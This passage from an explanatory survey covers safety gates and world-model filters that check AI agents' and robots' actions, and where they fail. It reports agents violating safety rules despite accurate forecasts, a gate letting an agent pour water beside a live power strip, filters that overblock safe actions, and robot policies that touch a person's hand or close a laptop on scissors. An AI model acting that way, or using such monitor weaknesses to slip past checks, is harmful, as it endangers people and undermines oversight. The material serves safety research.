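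Liu and colleagues designed HarnessAudit's overall score to keep agents from scoring well by doing nothing. It multiplies safety by a weighted average in which completion counts for 70%. Multiplying the two scores in the table gives a rough idea of the effect. Qwen scores 64 without forecasts, 70 with ordinary ones, and 12 with reversed ones. With unrelated text it scores 64, no better than with no gate. The other three agents gain only 1.5 to 2.4 points from ordinary forecasts, which could be chance.

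None of the published conditions includes a gate that randomly refuses the same share of actions as the ordinary gate. Such a gate would largely settle whether the forecasts help. If it matched the ordinary gate on both safety and completion, the forecasts would be adding nothing.

### Running the action in a copy first

In the last row of the table, Zhao's team replaced the forecast with a real result. They copied the current state into a sandbox, isolated from the live system, and ran the proposed action there. They then checked the outcome against the safety rules and passed the result to the gate. For Qwen and GLM, this was no safer than an ordinary forecast. Gemini gained 10 points of safety and completed slightly more of its work, so poor forecasts seem to have been limiting its gate.

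Violations continued even though the gate now had accurate information about each action. This agrees with the earlier test of JANUS, in which some attacks succeeded despite perfect foresight.

One reason a correct check of each step can miss harm is that the harm may come from something the agent fails to do. Turning on a stove to cook and carrying the food to the table are both safe, but leaving the stove on is dangerous. A gate can refuse an action, but it cannot make the agent turn the stove off. About three quarters of the household risks are of this kind, which may be one reason binding checks had so little effect there.

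The agent may also be unable to follow good advice. In one household run, it had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked this and recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulator did not allow that strip to be switched off. The agent then again proposed pouring. This time the world model put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, on the grounds that careful pouring would manage the hazard. The gate let the agent pour with the strip still live, and the run failed both the safety check and the task.

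A sandbox also cannot reproduce everything an action affects. A copy of a mail program can show that a message went to the right address, but not what the recipient will do with it. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends human approval for actions such as publishing software, using credentials or permanently deleting files, because their consequences can reach beyond the sandbox. A reliable forecast would often be most valuable for these actions.

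Some mistakes can be caught without a forecast or a sandbox. Althoubi built a checker that tests whether a terminal command has valid syntax, whether the program exists and whether it accepts the options given. On 9,930 commands, the checker caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones. Each check usually took about 3 milliseconds. The tests of syntax and program names caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. All the false alarms came from options the checker failed to find in the programs' help pages. When it stopped judging the most ambiguous type of option, the false alarm rate fell to 7% and it still caught as many invalid commands.

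The way an agent describes a file edit also affects whether mistakes are noticed. If it asks to replace lines by number and someone has since added a line above them, the edit lands in the wrong place without any error message. A shift of one line corrupted 99.1% of files in Althoubi's test. If the agent instead quotes the text it wants to replace, and the software requires a single exact match, an edit that no longer fits fails visibly. Such checks are easy to run and validate, but they establish only that the computer can carry out the instruction as written, so a correctly typed command to delete the wrong folder would pass.

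### What stronger agents might change

None of the four agents in Zhao's study was among the strongest available when the study appeared. A stronger world model might miss fewer risks, and a stronger agent might make better use of a warning. Qian's tests weakly support the second possibility, since only the two models from the GPT-5 family gained from the perfect simulator.

Stronger agents may also consult the world model less often. GPT-5.6-Terra consulted it less than any other agent on both of Zhao's benchmarks. Greater ability also doesn't guarantee safer conduct, because an agent that does more of the work has more opportunities to break a rule. When Liu and colleagues ran several models in the same agent software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74 for completion and 34 for safety, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56 for completion and 77 for safety.

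Because the same model usually served as both agent and predictor in Zhao's study, replacing it with a stronger one would change both at once. To find out which change matters, researchers would have to keep the agent fixed and improve only the predictor, then do the reverse. The value of the gate would also depend on how the stronger agent behaves without it. If that agent broke half as many rules unaided, a gate with the same recall would prevent half as many violations, while checking every action would take about as much work as before.

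## Robots that check actions against a learned world model

A guardrail such as SafePred takes several seconds to forecast the results of an action in words, but a robot arm may need a new command every 67 milliseconds. The check on a robot also has to allow for momentum. Once an arm has jerked an open bag of sweets upwards, the sweets will fall out whatever the arm does next, so detecting the spill when the first sweet lands on the table is too late to prevent it.

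Engineers add a safety filter to the robot. The robot's ordinary controller, usually called its policy, proposes a movement. The filter predicts the situation the movement would lead to and estimates whether the robot could still avoid failure from there. If it could, the robot makes the movement. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the movement it rates as safest.

### From camera images to a safety value

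The traditional way to build such a filter, reachability analysis, requires equations for how everything moves and an exact definition of failure. That works for collisions, where failure is a distance of zero, but nobody has good equations for a soft bag full of Skittles. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaced the equations with a world model learned from camera images.

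One part of their model compresses the images from two cameras into a long list of numbers, the latent state. Another part predicts how those numbers will change after a given movement. The training data were 1,300 recordings of a robot arm and a bag: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of lifts that spilled nothing and 150 of lifts that spilled. The team labelled the images that showed a spill and trained a classifier on them. For any latent state s, the classifier gives a margin, which is negative if the robot has already failed and positive otherwise.

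The margin describes only the present. The safety value V adds the future:

V(s) = min( margin(s), max over actions a of V(next(s, a)) )

Here next(s, a) is the state that the world model predicts after action a. The value is the worst margin the robot will meet from now on if it always chooses the best available action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the arm has just yanked the bag. The sweets are still inside, so the margin is +1, but even the best next movement leads to a state with a value of −0.8. The minimum of the two is −0.8, and the negative sign means that a spill is now unavoidable, so the filter has to block the yank itself.

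Nakamura and colleagues could not calculate V exactly, because the latent state for the bag contains nearly 100,000 numbers. Instead, they trained a neural network to approximate V by trial and error within the world model's predictions, which avoided spilling more real sweets. In use, the filter predicts only one movement ahead and checks V for the result, because V already accounts for what could happen later. In a simulated task with blocks that could topple, V became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and they finished falling at step 28.

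To test the filter on the real arm, the team deliberately trained a bad policy. It learned from people lifting the bag from its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets in. Without the seal, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15 runs, losing a single Skittle in three of them. The probability of a difference that large arising by chance is less than 3%. A well-trained policy lost one Skittle in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 without it, so there was little sign that the filter did harm by wrongly stopping safe actions. In 50 simulated runs with the blocks, the filter reduced topplings from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%.

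The same filter worked with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills with two kinds of M&M's. Their bags are stiffer, and the model had learned how a Skittles bag moves.

### Predictions of safety that are not real

Gaps in the training data can make a filter too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a simulated car's world model on data without right turns, the filter classified a crash as unavoidable if only a right turn could prevent it.

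The opposite error, predicting that a harmful action is safe, is more dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that must stay out of a forbidden zone. No car in the training data had entered the zone. When the team used the world model to predict a drive into it, the predicted car jumped to a safe spot elsewhere on the map.

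A filter that searches for the safest action will tend to find such errors. Suppose 100 movements are available, all of them would end in a spill, and the model has an independent 1% chance of wrongly predicting a safe result for each. The chance that at least one looks safe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and the "max" in the formula would then select that movement. An agent that keeps proposing actions until one passes creates the same problem, but here the search happens inside the safety check. The filter may also replace a harmless movement with a harmful one.

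Seo and colleagues' remedy, UNISafe, estimates how well the world model's training recordings cover each movement. They trained an ensemble of five small networks (ten for the car) on the same recordings to predict the next latent state. The networks' predictions tend to be similar for familiar movements and to differ for unfamiliar ones, where they had no data to learn from.

Each of the five networks predicts a bell curve, because some outcomes are random. UNISafe measures the uncertainty of the five curves combined and subtracts their average individual uncertainty. This removes the uncertainty due to chance and leaves the uncertainty due to what the model hasn't learned. The result is close to zero when all five networks predict the same wide curve, as they might for a bouncing ball, and high when they predict narrow curves in different places.

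A state with a score u above a cut-off ε then counts as a failure, just like a spill:

new margin = min( margin(s), κ × (ε − u) )

κ is a positive constant. Because the new margin goes into the formula for V, the filter also avoids states from which the robot would be unable to stay on familiar ground. The team added a rule for halting the robot if even the safest movement is too uncertain.

### Setting the cut-off with conformal prediction

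The filter interferes with ordinary work if the cut-off is too low and misses the model's errors if it is too high. Seo and colleagues set the cut-off by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses data kept out of training. DreamGuard's thresholds similarly came from runs known to be safe.

Suppose nine held-out runs have uncertainty scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.9, and engineers will accept false alarms on 20% of familiar runs. With N runs and an accepted rate α, the cut-off is the score at position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. In this example the position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the cut-off is 1.1. If a tenth run comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the ten gaps below, between and above the other nine. Two of those gaps lie above 1.1, so the chance of a false alarm is 20%. The scores don't have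 to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

For a robot playing Jenga, the game of pulling blocks out of a wooden tower, the team used 30 held-out runs and a rate of 10%. They scored each run by the uncertainty level that only a tenth of its steps exceeded, and took the 28th-smallest of the 30 scores as the cut-off. This guarantees that a new run of the same kind has at least a 90% chance of staying under the cut-off for at least nine tenths of its steps. That 90% is an average over all the sets of 30 runs the team might have collected. For about one set in 20, the true chance would be roughly 80% or less.

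As with DreamGuard, the guarantee covers false alarms but not missed dangers. The procedure would give the same guarantee even if the ensemble produced random numbers, though the filter would then be useless.

A worn gripper, a different tower or the filter itself can break the assumption that new runs resemble the held-out ones. Cao and Bansal (2026) note in *When World Models Lie* that the filter in their own conformal method may make recovery movements that take the robot into situations absent from the calibration runs.

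### What the uncertainty check added

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each row of the table covers 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Completed safely | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| World model only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| World model with UNISafe's uncertainty check | 72% | 20% | 8% |
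| Same, but without separating ignorance from chance | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The uncertainty check cut failures by a third, but one run in five still failed. With the check, the filter replaced 38% of the policy's movements, compared with 7% without it. The last row shows why the team separated uncertainty due to ignorance from uncertainty due to chance. A filter that treats all uncertainty as danger fails slightly less often but leaves more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

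In the simulated car test, where the true safe region is known, the filter classed 5% of unsafe states as safe at the calibrated cut-off. Raising the cut-off by 0.3 increased that to 56%.

For the hardware test, the team replayed 50 recorded sequences of Jenga movements that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 82% of replays with the ordinary filter and in 8% with UNISafe. This design largely avoids the problem of selective outcomes, because the original recordings show what the blocked movements would have done. But it measures only recall, so a filter that froze the arm at the first movement would have scored even better. The team also let a person play through the filter and reported that careful play could continue freely, but gave no count of false blocks.

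### When the networks agree on a wrong answer

An ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members share. Cao and Bansal tested UNISafe on a simulated car that entered a slippery patch and began to move 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The images looked familiar, so the networks' predictions still agreed, and Cao and Bansal call the ensemble "confidently wrong". Its disagreement score hardly changed before the car hit an obstacle.

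An alternative method compares each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later. Recent errors set the size of a region around the next predicted state, and the safety filter uses the lowest safety value anywhere in that region. If the predictions have been accurate, the region is small and the filter rarely intervenes. When the robot reached a slippery patch, the errors jumped, the region grew, and the filter steered the robot away in time.

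The researchers then compared four filters in 480 runs on a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, both UNISafe and the new method prevented many failures. When camera images reached the filters about two thirds of a second late, the new method rescued twice as many runs as the best older method. In a simulated task with a vase, however, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate after the researchers disturbed the world model, partly because it stalled when it kept classifying the robot's situation as unfamiliar.

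The new method also has a weakness, because it reacts to errors only after they appear. This helps on a slippery floor, where the first few errors do no damage, but not if the first error breaks the vase.

Images do not always contain the information needed to detect or predict a hazard. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives two kitchen examples. An ordinary colour camera cannot show that a pan is overheating, so the robot may not detect that it has already failed. The camera can show a spill, but if the bottle is opaque, the model can't predict the spill without information about whether the bottle is full.

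If a full bottle and an empty one produce the same latent state, the filter can prevent a spill only by also blocking the robot from tipping the empty bottle. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures how often recorded safe and unsafe movements overlap in this way. Of the three designs compared, the one with a separate image encoder trained only on safety labels had the least overlap, blocked the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. Such an encoder can preserve details that the general model discards, but only if the camera recorded them.

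### Testing a policy inside generated video

Developers can also use a world model before a robot is deployed, to estimate how often a policy will fail. They are then deciding whether to release the whole policy rather than whether to allow a single movement. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team described such a test in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team further trained Veo 2, a video-generation model, on recordings of two-armed robots. Given the current camera views and a series of planned arm positions, the model generates the views that would follow. The policy reacts to these images as if they came from real cameras.

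The team compared the simulator with more than 1,600 real trials. In the first comparison, eight versions of the policy attempted five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People watched each eight-second episode and marked it a success or a failure. Predicted and real success rates had a strong linear correlation across the eight versions. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but overestimated how often they would fail.

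Next, the team changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. They edited the images for the simulator, then rebuilt the scenes with real props. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success rates across the types of change was 0.86. The simulator correctly predicted that toys would lower the success rate least and a new object would lower it most. Its ranking errors were also small. The team took the largest gap in real success rates that the simulator put in the wrong order for each type of change, and these gaps averaged 0.06, or 6 percentage points. This is encouraging, but a correlation based on so few types of change is weak evidence. The predicted success rates were again too low.

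A simulator that ranks policies correctly is good enough for choosing between them, but a gate with a fixed threshold requires accurate failure rates. Suppose three policies fail in 10%, 20% and 30% of real attempts, and a simulator predicts 35%, 45% and 55%. The ranking is perfect and the correlation is 1, yet a gate that accepts failure rates up to 25% would refuse all three policies when it should accept two. Engineers could measure the 25-point error in real trials and subtract it from later predictions, as long as the error stays the same in new scenes.

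The team also used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour by running the policy in generated scenes that contained hazards. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid without removing the scissors lying on the laptop. The real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways when the team rebuilt these scenes with props. This confirms that the simulator can find real dangers, but the team did not measure what share of the policy's dangerous behaviours it would find. The simulator still had difficulty simulating contact with small objects, and in one video a new object spontaneously appeared beside the gripper.

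### Simulators that turn failures into successes

Veo was too pessimistic, but other world models are too optimistic, which is more dangerous. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) altered successful robot movements so that they should fail, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early. They then tested whether 12 world model configurations predicted the failure. Nine did so in fewer than half of the cases.

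Robot recordings consist mostly of successes, and more training on them can make a world model more biased toward depicting success. After further training on demonstrations, the smaller version of a world model called DreamDojo depicted normal tasks as completed in 92% of cases, up from 14%. But its score for preserving failures fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. Part of that fall may be less alarming than it looks, because the model rarely depicted success before the extra training and so had fewer chances to depict a false one. The larger version scored 12.8% on preserving failures both before and after the extra training.

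Vision-language models scored most of these videos and agreed with human experts in over 85% of cases. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that every benchmark report name its judge and, where possible, measure its agreement with human experts, because a learned judge adds its own errors.

Better training can reduce the bias. The baseline world models in *DreamTrue* (2026) tended to predict that the robot would complete the task even after a failed grasp. A model trained further to follow the robot's actions more faithfully reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and had almost no overall bias. The test covered three tasks in a conventional simulator and did not use a real robot.

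Even an accurate success rate may not show the conditions in which a policy fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven video world models with conventional simulators and, for two tasks, with a real humanoid robot. On one set of simulated tasks, the best model's success rates correlated at 0.60 with the reference across five policies, but its correlation for the stage at which the policies failed was only 0.05. Repeating the reference runs gave correlations above 0.9 on both measures, so chance explains little of the difference. An engineer who relied on the model might work on how a robot places objects when it is actually failing to grip them.

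Zhang and colleagues also selected 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes in which a policy's success rate differed sharply. The seven world models understated the difference in 400 of 420 comparisons. Choosing pairs with large differences makes some understatement likely, but the errors were often severe. In one pair, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate in the reference simulator from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted that the policy would do better after the turn, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.
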